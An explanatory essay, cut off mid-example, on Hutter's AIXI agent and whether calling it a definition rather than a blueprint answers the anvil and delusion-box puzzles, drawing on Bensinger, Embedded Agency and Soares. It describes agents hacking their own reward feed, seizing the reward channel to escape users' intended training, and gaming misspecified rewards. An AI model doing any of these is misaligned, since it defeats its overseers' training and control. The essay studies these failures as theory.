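# AIXI as a Standard of Ideal Behavior: Does the Defense Answer the Anvil and Delusion-Box Puzzles?

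## What AIXI is and what the two puzzles say about it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent meant to learn and act optimally in any computable environment, assuming unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. The definition fits on one line and combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced it, and sequential decision theory works out the best course of action when the probabilities are known. The name is a spelling of AIξ, where the Greek letter xi is Hutter's symbol for the probabilities he adapted from Solomonoff.

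AIXI cannot be built, because no computer program can carry out its whole calculation. AI theorists have still used it as a reference point for a quarter of a century. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI", the theory around AIXI, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls that endpoint theoretically well understood. Critics have raised two thought experiments against AIXI. In one, a physical AIXI drops an anvil on its own hardware, and in the other it feeds itself false rewards.

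### Actions, percepts and rewards

An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives the example of chess, in which the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's only aim is to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of m cycles.

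The history is everything the agent has sent and received so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the task is to find the best one. If the agent knew its environment exactly, this would be ordinary planning. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, one could go through every possible behavior and keep the one that brings the most reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007, dating from 2003) treats this case as trivial. The difficulty is choosing well without knowing which environment the agent is interacting with.

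### The equation, term by term

AIXI deals with this ignorance by considering every computable environment at once. For this purpose an environment is a computer program, q, that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Write aₖ for the action in cycle k, oₖ for the observation and rₖ for the reward. Hutter then gives the rule for the next action as follows:

```
aₖ := argmax   Σ    …   max    Σ    [rₖ + … + rₘ]   Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
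        aₖ    oₖrₖ      aₘ    oₘrₘ                  q
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program q that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ as input.

The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. These starting weights form the universal prior. The prior quantifies Occam's razor by giving simple environments the most weight. It also follows a maxim that Hutter credits to Epicurus, to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, since even a very long program keeps some weight. A program's length depends on the language, so the definition needs a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), called the reference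 machine, on which to measure it. A different reference machine gives somewhat different weights. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives some probability. It includes random environments, because one can treat a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones.

AIXI needs no additional mechanism to learn. At cycle k, any program whose output doesn't match the percepts received through cycle k−1 drops out of the sum. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist, who starts by admitting every possible world and narrows the set as data come in.

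The next part, the bracket, holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, m, which is called the horizon. Its value differs for each imagined future, and the remaining symbols combine those futures.

The Σ and max operators alternate. Each max picks the agent's best action, and each Σ averages over the percepts that might come back, since the agent does not control those. The operators follow the order of events. The agent will have seen the percept of cycle k before it chooses the action of cycle k+1, so its later choices can depend on what it finds out. Game programs search in a similar way, alternating between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI uses a weighted average over percepts instead of an opponent's reply. The result is an enormous tree of possibilities that reaches to the end of the agent's life.

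Each later max in this part of the formula stands for a choice that AIXI expects to make itself, by the same rule, and this assumption matters for the anvil puzzle. In a short summary of AIXI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that the agent maximizes on the assumption that its future selves, up to the horizon, will update and maximize in the same way.

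Finally, the argmax on the far left returns the action with the highest value. The weights in the formula do not add up to one, as probabilities should, but this does not affect the choice of action, because dividing every action's value by the same constant would not change which is highest.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agent has two buttons, left and right, and a lifetime of three cycles, and that it weighs only two programs. Under program P, which is 2 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under program Q, which is 4 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 4. AIXI itself would weigh infinitely many programs, and real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length between P and Q affects their relative odds.

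P has a weight of 2⁻², or 1/4, and Q has a weight of 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. That makes the odds four to one, or 80% for P and 20% for Q. The left button pays the same under both programs and so teaches the agent nothing. A single press of the right button settles the matter. The sensible plans have these values:

| Plan | Total if P is true (80%) | Total if Q is true (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
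| Left every time | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Left, left, right | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Left, right, then the better button | 2 | 9 | 3.4 |
| Right, then the better button twice | 2 | 12 | 4.0 |

So the agent presses right, although it thinks the button will probably give no reward. Suppose it gives none. Q predicted a reward of 4, so Q is ruled out and P's share rises from 80% to 100%. The agent presses left in the two remaining cycles and ends up with 2, one less than if it had never experimented. Pressing right was still the correct choice by the equation's standard, given what the agent knew at the start. With only one cycle left, it would have pressed left, because a certain reward of 1 is better than an expected 0.8. Curiosity doesn't have to be written into the rule, because an agent that plans ahead will give up some reward for information when it has enough time left to use it.

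The agent lost little by experimenting because it could still press the left button afterwards. Hutter describes another pair of environments in which the first action can't be undone. It leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, or to "hell", with a reward of 0, and the two environments differ only in which action leads where. The agent can tell which environment it is in after one step, but by then it can't use the knowledge, so no agent can do well in both.

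### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can therefore affect the agent only by sending it percepts. Nothing in the environment can slow the agent's calculation, switch the agent off, or replace the rule it uses to choose actions.

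In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. They repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player learns a great deal about the game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. The player's character may die many times, but the player does not believe that the game is running the player's own mind, and nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain.

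An agent modeled in this way is a Cartesian agent. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, as people and robots are, and that world can read, damage or change it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the two kinds with Alexei, who plays a game from the outside, and Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as everything around her. Emmy therefore cannot treat herself as an indivisible unit, and some of the dangers she faces come from inside her own reasoning. The paper describes AIXI as a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. Hutter's own papers call AIXI "embedded" in an unknown environment, but they mean only that the agent and the environment interact.

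### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Unlike its environments, AIXI is also incomputable. To apply the equation, one has to know which programs reproduce a given string of percepts. Some programs print the right percepts for a while and then keep running without printing anything, and there is no general method for determining whether such a program will ever print another percept. This is Alan Turing's halting problem. A computer could run the programs for longer and longer and revise its choice of action as results came in. On Hutter's account that choice would eventually settle, but nobody could ever be sure that it had. Hutter calls this "limit-computable", though the exact degree of incomputability depends on details of the definition.

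The environments in AIXI's hypothesis class are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true value. AIXI's own behavior is not lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable either, so it falls outside the class of worlds that the first AIXI considers. Any theorem that assumes the true environment is in the class no longer applies to that world.

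The same is true of a world that contains AIXI itself. No program on AIXI's list describes such a world, so no amount of evidence could lead AIXI to the exact hypothesis that some object in its environment computes what it computes. The list does include programs for worlds that contain computable agents, such as a chess computer or a computable imitation of AIXI.

Hutter defined one such imitation, AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits that answer within t steps per cycle. It follows the program with the highest estimate of its future reward among those that provably never overestimate it. This takes around t·2^l steps per cycle.

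### The two puzzles

The anvil puzzle comes from Yudkowsky, and its earliest statement seems to be a blog comment from the late 2000s, written against the claim that anyone with enough computing time could build a working AI out of AIXItl. *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, preserves the comment's wording, which says that both agents would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. Imagine AIXI running on a computer in a room, with a robot arm and an anvil within reach. Every hypothesis it considers is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts. None of them allows an event in the room to alter the rule that picks the actions, because AIXI treats that rule as being outside the room. AIXI can therefore represent a blow to the computer only as an action followed by percepts, and some hypothesis will predict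 that those percepts bring a high reward. AIXI also assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until the horizon. Dropping the anvil therefore looks like pressing the right-hand button in the example, a gamble that might lose a cycle or two but might bring a high reward, when in fact it destroys the computer and there are no more cycles. In 2003 Hutter had raised the milder worry that a robot that starts from scratch may work perfectly until its battery runs flat, and so get no chance to learn that it should have recharged.

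The delusion box comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). It stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before they reach it. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which works in the usual way, and a box through which every percept passes on its way to the agent. Each action combines an ordinary act on the inner environment with a small program that the box runs on the incoming percept. At the start, the box passes percepts on unchanged. But the reward is part of the percept, so the agent can have the box replace any reward with a 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximizing agent modeled on AIXI will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists, and that it will probably then neglect the task its designers had in mind. The idea predates the paper. Hutter had mentioned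 in 2003 that AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback, and according to the GreaterWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so escape its users' intended training.

Both puzzles imagine AIXI as a running machine. Hutter presents AIXI as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm, and a definition has no hardware for an anvil to hit and no wire to tamper with. But people also use AIXI as the standard of ideal behavior, and an agent that destroys itself or settles for fake rewards would be a strange standard for real agents. Do the puzzles count against the definition, or only against a machine that nobody proposed to build?

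## The defense: AIXI defines ideal behavior and is not a blueprint

Hutter says AIXI is meant to give AI research an exact target. His survey *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI the gold standard for practical general-purpose AI programs. His 2012 overview repeats the phrase and describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior. If AIXI's purpose is to serve as such a standard, the two puzzles seem misdirected.

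### Why Hutter wanted a definition

Hutter thinks the key problem in AI is that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, and the 2012 overview blames this for much circular argument. The 2009 survey explains that computing power cannot replace a definition. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because those problems are hard even to state exactly. Hutter suggests AIXI as an exact statement of the whole AI problem. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a university course, describes the aim as a mathematical and "not computational" definition of general intelligence.

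The definition comes from joint work with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In words, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter, in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, a talk from 2016, gives the formal version:

```
Υ(π)  =   Σ   2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
          μ
```

Here π is a policy and μ ranges over the environments. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight, as they do in the universal prior. An agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards, and AIXI is the policy with the highest sum.

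According to the talk, one virtue of this measure is that it doesn't restrict an agent's internal workings. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever they are made of. The formula has no term for the chance that a machine will break and stop following its policy.

Hutter prefers such a definition to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the test gives developers no guidance, so they can only build systems by trial and error and then run the test. A formal definition gives them an objective to analyze, and they might even prove how close a system comes to it.

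In the same interview Hutter called AIXI "completely useless from a practical point of view", though he did not mean this as a criticism. A researcher stuck on a design choice can look at how AIXI handles the same problem and borrow part of the answer. When Fridman later asked what it would take to build a general AI, Hutter joked, "So you want a blueprint now". He then discussed whether an AI needs a body, without mentioning AIXI. He thought a physical robot would probably be more of a distraction than a help at this stage, and that an agent in a simulated world was the more promising start.

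### The chess and energy comparisons

Hutter explains the use of an unbuildable ideal by comparing it to perfect play in chess. John von Neumann's minimax rule defines perfect play in such games. A player considers every way the game could end and works backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move. Suppose White can choose between two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that lets White win and another that makes White lose. After the second, every reply leads to a draw. Black would answer the first move with the reply that makes White lose, so White should count that move as a loss and choose the second.

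The same reasoning settles every position in principle, but no computer can carry it out from the start of a chess game because there are too many possible continuations. Chess programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead, skip lines that seem unpromising and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. Programmers can describe this procedure as an approximation to minimax.

Hutter wants AIXI to play the same part for general AI. By his account, most researchers start with a system that runs and try to make it more general. He proposes to start with the ideal and replace each impossible part with a feasible one. For example, an ordinary data compressor can replace the search for short programs, and a sampling method from computer Go can replace the search through the full tree of possible futures. The 2024 textbook includes algorithms of both kinds for readers to implement.

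The comparison with minimax chess is imperfect. No computer could run AIXI exactly, whereas a large enough one could play minimax chess exactly. The anvil puzzle also depends on real agents being part of the environment they act on, and a chess computer is not one of the pieces on its board.

The comparison with energy is about the value of a formal definition. Hutter, who trained in physics, told Fridman that energy was a mysterious concept for a long time, and that a complete formal definition helped a lot. People likewise confused speed with acceleration until physicists defined both. The 2012 overview lists other concepts that were once vague, including sets, infinity, temperature and time. A definition of energy doesn't build or approximate anything, so engineers wouldn't judge it as a design for an engine. It is useful because it lets people prove things that they could previously only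 argue about.

But the energy comparison also sets a standard that AIXI has to meet. Physicists kept their definition of energy because measurements show that the quantity it defines is conserved. Nobody can check a definition of ideal behavior by measurement. People can only work out which action it recommends in a particular case, such as the anvil or the delusion box, and ask whether that action is the best one. Hutter seems to accept the general point, since the 2012 overview grants that a formal definition may not match the intuitive idea and says that researchers can then compare alternatives and choose among them. So when the definition appears to recommend something stupid, it is not enough to reply that it is only a definition. A defender also has to show that the case lies outside the setting the definition covers.

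### The argument in steps

Hutter's statements of purpose do not add up to a premise-by-premise answer to the two puzzles. A reconstruction from them would go roughly as follows:

1. A definition of ideal behavior is correct if it picks out the best behavior in the setting it describes. Whether anyone can build an agent that behaves this way is a separate question.
2. AIXI's setting is an agent that exchanges actions and percepts with an unknown environment and has no other contact with it.
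3. AIXI picks out the best behavior in that setting.
4. The puzzles imagine a machine that its environment can affect in other ways, for example by crushing it.
5. **Thus:** the puzzles do not show that the definition is wrong.

On this view the critics attack a straw man. They treat a definition as a design and then show that the design would fail.

The first two premises seem true. The third depends on theorems about AIXI's optimality, and the 2009 survey acknowledges that there is still no convincing notion of optimality.

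The fourth premise fits the anvil much better than the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's box is part of the environment and changes only the agent's percepts, which AIXI's setting allows an environment to control. Even an agent with no body could come across such a box. So a defender needs another answer to the delusion box. They could say that AIXI is right to take the fake rewards, or that the fault lies in the choice of reward and not in the rule for maximizing it.

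Even if every step of the defense holds, AIXI would be the correct standard only for agents that their environment cannot damage. The people who need a gold standard are building agents that run on hardware, which can be damaged. Hutter's writings also contain stronger claims that would make AIXI relevant to those builders, but these claims are easier to attack.

### Three claims about AIXI

The weakest claim, the definition claim, is that AIXI correctly defines optimal behavior for an agent separate from its environment. Hutter makes this claim in his 2012 overview, where he presents AIXI as a sound and complete theory of an optimal rational agent. He does not state the restriction to separate agents there, but his model of two machines joined by two tapes imposes it. A puzzle about a physical machine cannot refute this claim, because no physical machine is separate from its environment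 in the required sense.

The approximation claim is that real agents improve as they come closer to AIXI. Calling AIXI a standard more or less implies this, and the 2009 survey says that practical programs should aim at AIXI. The 2016 talk goes a little further and equates a high score on Υ with practical usefulness. Every real agent is a physical machine, so the anvil puzzle is relevant here. If an approximation copies AIXI's disregard for its own hardware, a closer approximation could make a worse robot. The puzzle doesn't prove that this happens. An approximation might be too weak to run into the problem, or its designers might add safeguards that the ideal lacks. Settling the question would take evidence about actual agents.

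The boldest claim is the reduction claim, which holds that, given AIXI, the only problems left in building AI are computational. The abstract of Hutter's 2016 talk says that the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". The 2009 survey also says that only computational problems remain, though it puts the word "only" in quotation marks. It offers two further comparisons in support. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, is a complete theory of chemical processes, and the standard axioms of set theory removed the paradoxes that had troubled the subject. Hutter suggests that solving the conceptual part moved the whole field forward in both cases. According to a forum transcript of a 2024 talk, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he put the claim more bluntly, saying that with infinite computing power we could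 already have superintelligence, but that even Google doesn't have enough.

The anvil most threatens the claim that AIXI reduces the problem of building AI to a computational one. This claim covers every obstacle to building AI, so one non-computational obstacle would refute it. Suppose somebody solved the computational problem and built a device that output AIXI's choices without delay. If the robot carrying the device then crushed it, more computing power would not have helped, and the missing piece would be conceptual. A defender cannot reply here that AIXI was never a design, because the reduction claim is about how much work remains before there is one.

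A simpler difficulty is that AIXI maximizes whatever reward it receives, so somebody has to decide what to reward. In the interview, Hutter gave the example of a program that controls an elevator, which he credited to Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning. If the designers penalize only the time people spend waiting, the elevator picks everyone up and never lets them out. If they penalize waiting and riding time together, it stops serving the top floor, because on average the trip isn't worth it. A faster computer would not correct either mistake, since the program is already doing what it is rewarded for. Hutter added that AI safety researchers study more serious versions of the same problem. It seems fair to answer that AIXI was never meant to supply the goals, but then choosing them is a conceptual problem that AIXI leaves open, and the reduction claim is too strong as stated.

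### Hutter's own robot

AIXI's proponents have themselves described it in a physical body. The 2012 overview describes a hypothetical humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, with an AIXI brain. Its observations come from cameras, microphones and other sensors. Its actions control a loudspeaker, the motors in its limbs and possibly some of its internal functions. Its reward depends on its own condition, such as its battery level and the state of its body parts, and on rewards and punishments from a teacher. The robot starts with essentially no knowledge of the world, so at first it needs the teacher's guidance.

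Hutter then imagines this robot let loose in society and asks how it would behave. He thinks it likely would not take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system, because it would die and lose its long-term reward. Whether it would kill itself depends on whether its upbringing led it to expect heaven or hell afterwards. It would likely improve itself, since this would bring more reward. He leaves other questions open, including whether curiosity might kill it and whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it from the start. Those two questions are very close to the anvil puzzle. Hutter describes most of this area as unexplored and writes that some of the questions need rigorous study before anyone risks the experiment.

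The robot appears again in the 2016 talk, on a slide about a "mortal embodied" agent. One version looks after a child, and Hutter expects it to maintain itself because it needs to keep working to earn its reward. Another has to survive without human company near Alpha Centauri, and he recommends training it in a safe environment first. He says self-preservation would come from the designers, who would tie the reward to the condition of the robot's parts.

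Hutter's thought experiment about a robot is not a plan for building one, so it does not make AIXI a blueprint. He used it to argue that a formal theory lets researchers turn such questions into mathematics. Still, it weakens the complaint that critics change the subject when they give AIXI a body. Hutter also used the equation to predict how a physical machine would behave. He reached most of his answers by asking which course would bring the robot the most reward, as though its brain would keep applying the equation whatever happened to its body.

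Hutter has since extended that use to safety research. The abstract of the 2024 talk, included in the online publication list *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, describes AIXI and its variants as "ideally suited" to studying the safety of superintelligent systems with mathematical rigor. In that role AIXI is a model of machines that people might one day build, and the model may be inaccurate. If a real superintelligence would know that it runs on hardware and AIXI cannot know this, a safety theorem about AIXI might not apply to the real system.

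### What other defenders say

In March 2014, *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presented the critics' case at length on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Bensinger anticipated the defense, objecting to the induction theory behind AIXI because it is Cartesian, not because it is an uncomputable idealization. The reply that AIXI is only an ideal would therefore not have answered the objection. Three AIXI researchers sent comments, which Bensinger published without their names.

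The first two were willing to discuss an AIXI inside a robot, and much of what they wrote concerns what it would come to believe about damage and death. The second called Bensinger's essay far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI, but thought its arguments would be interesting only once AIXI was well beyond human intelligence.

The third specialist came closest to the defense in its modest form. This researcher was not sure that approximating AIXI is the way to build a general intelligence that computers can run, but thought that AIXI, or something like it, is a useful theoretical benchmark. The researcher also predicted that approximations would do very well in the real world, and added that designers of a real agent have to restrict the set of environments it considers and can then fit its learning and exploration to that set. This amounts to giving up the reduction claim,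 at least in its literal form, because AIXI's definition doesn't specify which environments to leave out.

The most active defender in recent years is Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 paper about embeddedness failures. In a post called *the aixi perspective on ai safety*, Wyeth argues that essentially all theoretical methods idealize, so AIXI should be judged by whether it is useful for thinking about the problem at hand. He grants that applying the theory to real, finite systems often takes a lot of work. He also suspects that objections about embedded agents matter less for the current kind of AI progress, in which developers train large predictive models and then shape them with rewards, and AI speeds up software engineering more than it rewrites itself. Wyeth warns readers that his career gives him an incentive to judge AIXI favorably.

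Wyeth had also answered the critics one at a time, in a post first titled "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". He later dropped that title, calling it "a drastic overstatement", and now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. In the post, he accepts that AIXI is not an embedded agent and that this is unrealistic for a robot. He mainly replies that the critics have rarely shown precisely where the failure occurs, and that some very small change to AIXI might overcome or at least patch it.

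This defense differs from the one in the numbered argument, where the fact that AIXI is not part of its world puts the anvil puzzle outside the definition's scope. Wyeth considers that fact a real limitation and thinks researchers should find out exactly what follows from it. Hutter has joined that work. He and Wyeth begin their paper by recalling that AIXI was intended as a formal gold standard for artificial general intelligence. They then say that it would presumably be important for such an intelligence to be aware that it exists within the universe and that its computations obey the laws of physics.

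## The critics' case: separating the agent from its world removes the problem to be solved

Wyeth and Hutter regard an agent's awareness of its own place in the universe as something AIXI lacks and researchers might be able to add. AIXI's best-known critics think this awareness is the main thing a theory of agents has to explain. They argue that Hutter solved a different and easier problem by putting the agent outside the world. They do not object to idealization as such. Most of them have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the research also concerns agents that nobody could build.

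### Which idealizations the critics accept

Yudkowsky defends the study of unbuildable programs in his essay *Unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Claude Shannon gave one for chess in 1950, the exhaustive search that Hutter uses as his comparison. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion.

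Yudkowsky contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe. In 1836 Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that a person must be hidden inside, but also that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess has to follow from any other. Faster gears would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what the gears should do. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what solving it involves.

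By this standard AIXI is an achievement, and Yudkowsky calls it a watershed for research on AI alignment. Because Hutter had specified the agent completely, nobody could say "Oh, I didn't mean that" when critics pointed out that it would try to seize its reward channel. In the 2015 summary, Yudkowsky compares AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic object that one has to understand before trying harder cases.

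The essay then separates unlimited computing power from four other assumptions, which Yudkowsky calls "unrealism": the agent knows its environment perfectly; it can simulate the whole environment, because it is larger than the environment or because the environment is very simple; the environment waits while the agent thinks; and only percepts and actions pass between the two. AIXI makes all of these assumptions except the first, since it has to learn about its environment.

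The distinction matters for Hutter's comparison with chess. A chess program with a faster computer can search more moves and come closer to Shannon's ideal. But changing a separate agent's computing power never makes it part of its world. In AIXI, the two sorts of assumption are also connected, because the agent has more computing power than any environment in its hypothesis class. Some later versions of AIXI avoid this mismatch by giving the agent and its environments the same computing power.

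Yudkowsky warns that an unbounded analysis can go wrong in two ways. The first is to assume away the confusing part. Suppose the question is how an agent could trust a successor it builds to keep its goals. The question becomes trivial if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable. The second is to give the confusing part a symbol without explaining it. A theorist might write down the agent's expected reward and add a single term for all the effects its actions have on its own hardware, without saying how to compute that term. Yudkowsky suggests that papers of both kinds are suspiciously easy to write.

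AIXI's separation from its environment may be the first mistake. Yudkowsky says that a simple program with unlimited computing power would behave superintelligently if it maximized a reward signal and only percepts and actions could cross the barrier between it and its environment. When he wrote the essay, nobody had a solution, even with unlimited computing power, for an agent whose barrier leaks, so that it can take drugs or drop an anvil on its head. If that is right, such an agent poses a problem that computing power alone can't solve.

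### Bensinger's missing hypotheses

According to Bensinger, the missing piece is bridge hypotheses, the beliefs a physical agent needs about how its experiences, such as camera images and memories, connect to its picture of the world. One example is a belief about which chip holds its memories. An agent can be wrong about these hypotheses and should be able to revise them when the evidence changes.

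AIXI has one such connection and can't revise it. Its experiences are whatever the environment program prints, an assumption Bensinger calls a bridge axiom. AIXI can represent any computable account of what does the printing, but it can't represent the possibility that some pattern of bits inside that account is its own experience of seeing the number 4.

Suppose engineers put AIXI in a robot with a sensor that reads the robot's memory chip. AIXI will learn to predict the sensor's readings, including how they change when someone holds a magnet near the chip. According to Bensinger, it will still be certain that the magnet can't corrupt its memories. An agent with a bridge hypothesis could infer that the magnet would make it remember wrongly and so choose badly, and would keep the magnet away.

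One of the AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's work replied that AIXI can represent many changes to its body. Suppose that from cycle 718 on, the robot moves its right arm whenever AIXI orders it to move the left. This is a computable environment, so it is already in the hypothesis class and AIXI can learn about it.

The reply seems correct for damage to the arms, but it doesn't easily extend to damage to the part that chooses. AIXI would deal with crossed wires by adjusting its orders to compensate. If the magnet impairs the choosing itself, nothing is left to make the correction, yet every later "max" in AIXI's equation stands for a choice that AIXI expects to make properly. In the post *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth concedes the general point that classical decision theory, when naively extended to a series of choices, ignores the risk that a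 poisoned or sleep-deprived person will decide badly later.

Bensinger wrote much of his case as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia raises a better objection, which is that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, and any reasoner that understood its own physical nature would presumably be computable too. If such a reasoner predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will come to rely on its predictions.

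Bensinger answers that AIXI favors programs only for how well they predict its percepts. Until something seriously alters the agent, the program that models the agent as part of the physical world predicts no better than some of its rivals. Those rivals make the same predictions about everything so far but different ones about what happens when the hardware changes, and he expects some of them to be simpler and so to get more weight. A better approximation of AIXI would only reproduce those weights more accurately, so it would not supply the missing hypotheses.

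This argument depends on the rival programs being simpler, which Bensinger asserts but does not prove. A program that treats damage to the robot as ordinary physics might be quite short, since it needs no exception for one machine.

His argument from other minds seems stronger to me than the one about simplicity... 

because it needs no such premise. A person who is wondering about a hallucinogen can watch what it does to other people and infer what it would do in their own case. AIXI could predict those people's behavior at least as well. But it has no hypothesis on which it is the same sort of thing as they are, so it can't apply the lesson to itself.

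Wyeth points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body are separate, and suggests that evolution used pain to patch the problem. That is some evidence that an agent can manage without a correct theory of itself. But those people also knew that wine and blows to the head affect thinking, and AIXI can't represent that kind of knowledge. Bensinger had no finished alternative. He has Xia complain that "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm", and he answers with an informal sketch of bridge hypotheses.

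### What Emmy has to do and AIXI does not

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researchers who wrote *Embedded Agency*, use AIXI as "a bit of a foil" but also as an inspiration. They feel that they really understand how Alexei, the player outside the game, works. They want to understand Emmy, who lives inside her world, equally well. They divide what they don't understand into four overlapping problems:

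| Problem | What Emmy has to do | Why AIXI never has to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare her options, although her choice is itself a fact about the world | Its action is an input to every environment program, so it can try each one |
| Embedded world-models | Reason with models much smaller than the world, none of them exactly right | It is larger than its world and can hold complete models of it |
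| Robust delegation | Improve herself, or build a smarter successor, without losing her goals | It stays the same until the horizon |
| Subsystem alignment | Keep her own parts from working against her | It treats itself as a single unit |

The decision theory problem shows why more computing power might not help. Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she wants as much money as possible. AIXI would feed each action into its environment programs and compare the results. Emmy's choice is part of the environment, so if she understands herself well enough, she may be able to work out what she will do. Suppose she is certain to take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, and the usual formula for the consequences of taking it divides zero by zero.

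Demski and Garrabrant describe a version in which an agent knows its own source code and the code of its universe. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

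The agent goes wrong because of the statement P, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

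Extra computing power does harm here, because an agent that stopped searching early would take the $10. But the example concerns agents that decide by proof, so it doesn't show that a real robot would take the $5. People have no such trouble. Demski and Garrabrant ask how real agents manage to take the $10 when the obvious ways of formalizing the choice fail. AIXI can't help answer this because its actions come from outside the world.

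### Soares's game

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, looked for a case in which a physical AIXItl would do worse than a much simpler program. He chose AIXItl because it is computable, so it could in principle run inside a simulated world. His world is Botworld, a grid on which robots move and carry things. Each robot has a computer whose memory has separate registers for the program, the input, and the robot's next command.

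The game has two squares, two robots and five steps. Rob starts in the left square, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right square with cargo worth $100, and Rob can't take it by force in the time available. Rob's score is the value of the cargo in the home square at the end. Omega will swap its $100 cargo for Rob's $1 cargo, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade.

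Omega can read Rob's registers. It can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl to see what Rob will do, so it inspects only the first eight registers. It looks there for a short program, in a fixed form, that will obviously drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. The remaining registers may hold anything, including a program for Rob to resume after the trade. Omega may turn away some honest robots, but it only cares about never being cheated.

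To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move right, into Omega's square.
2. Wait, with the first eight registers in the required form, while Omega reads them.
3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Carry it home.

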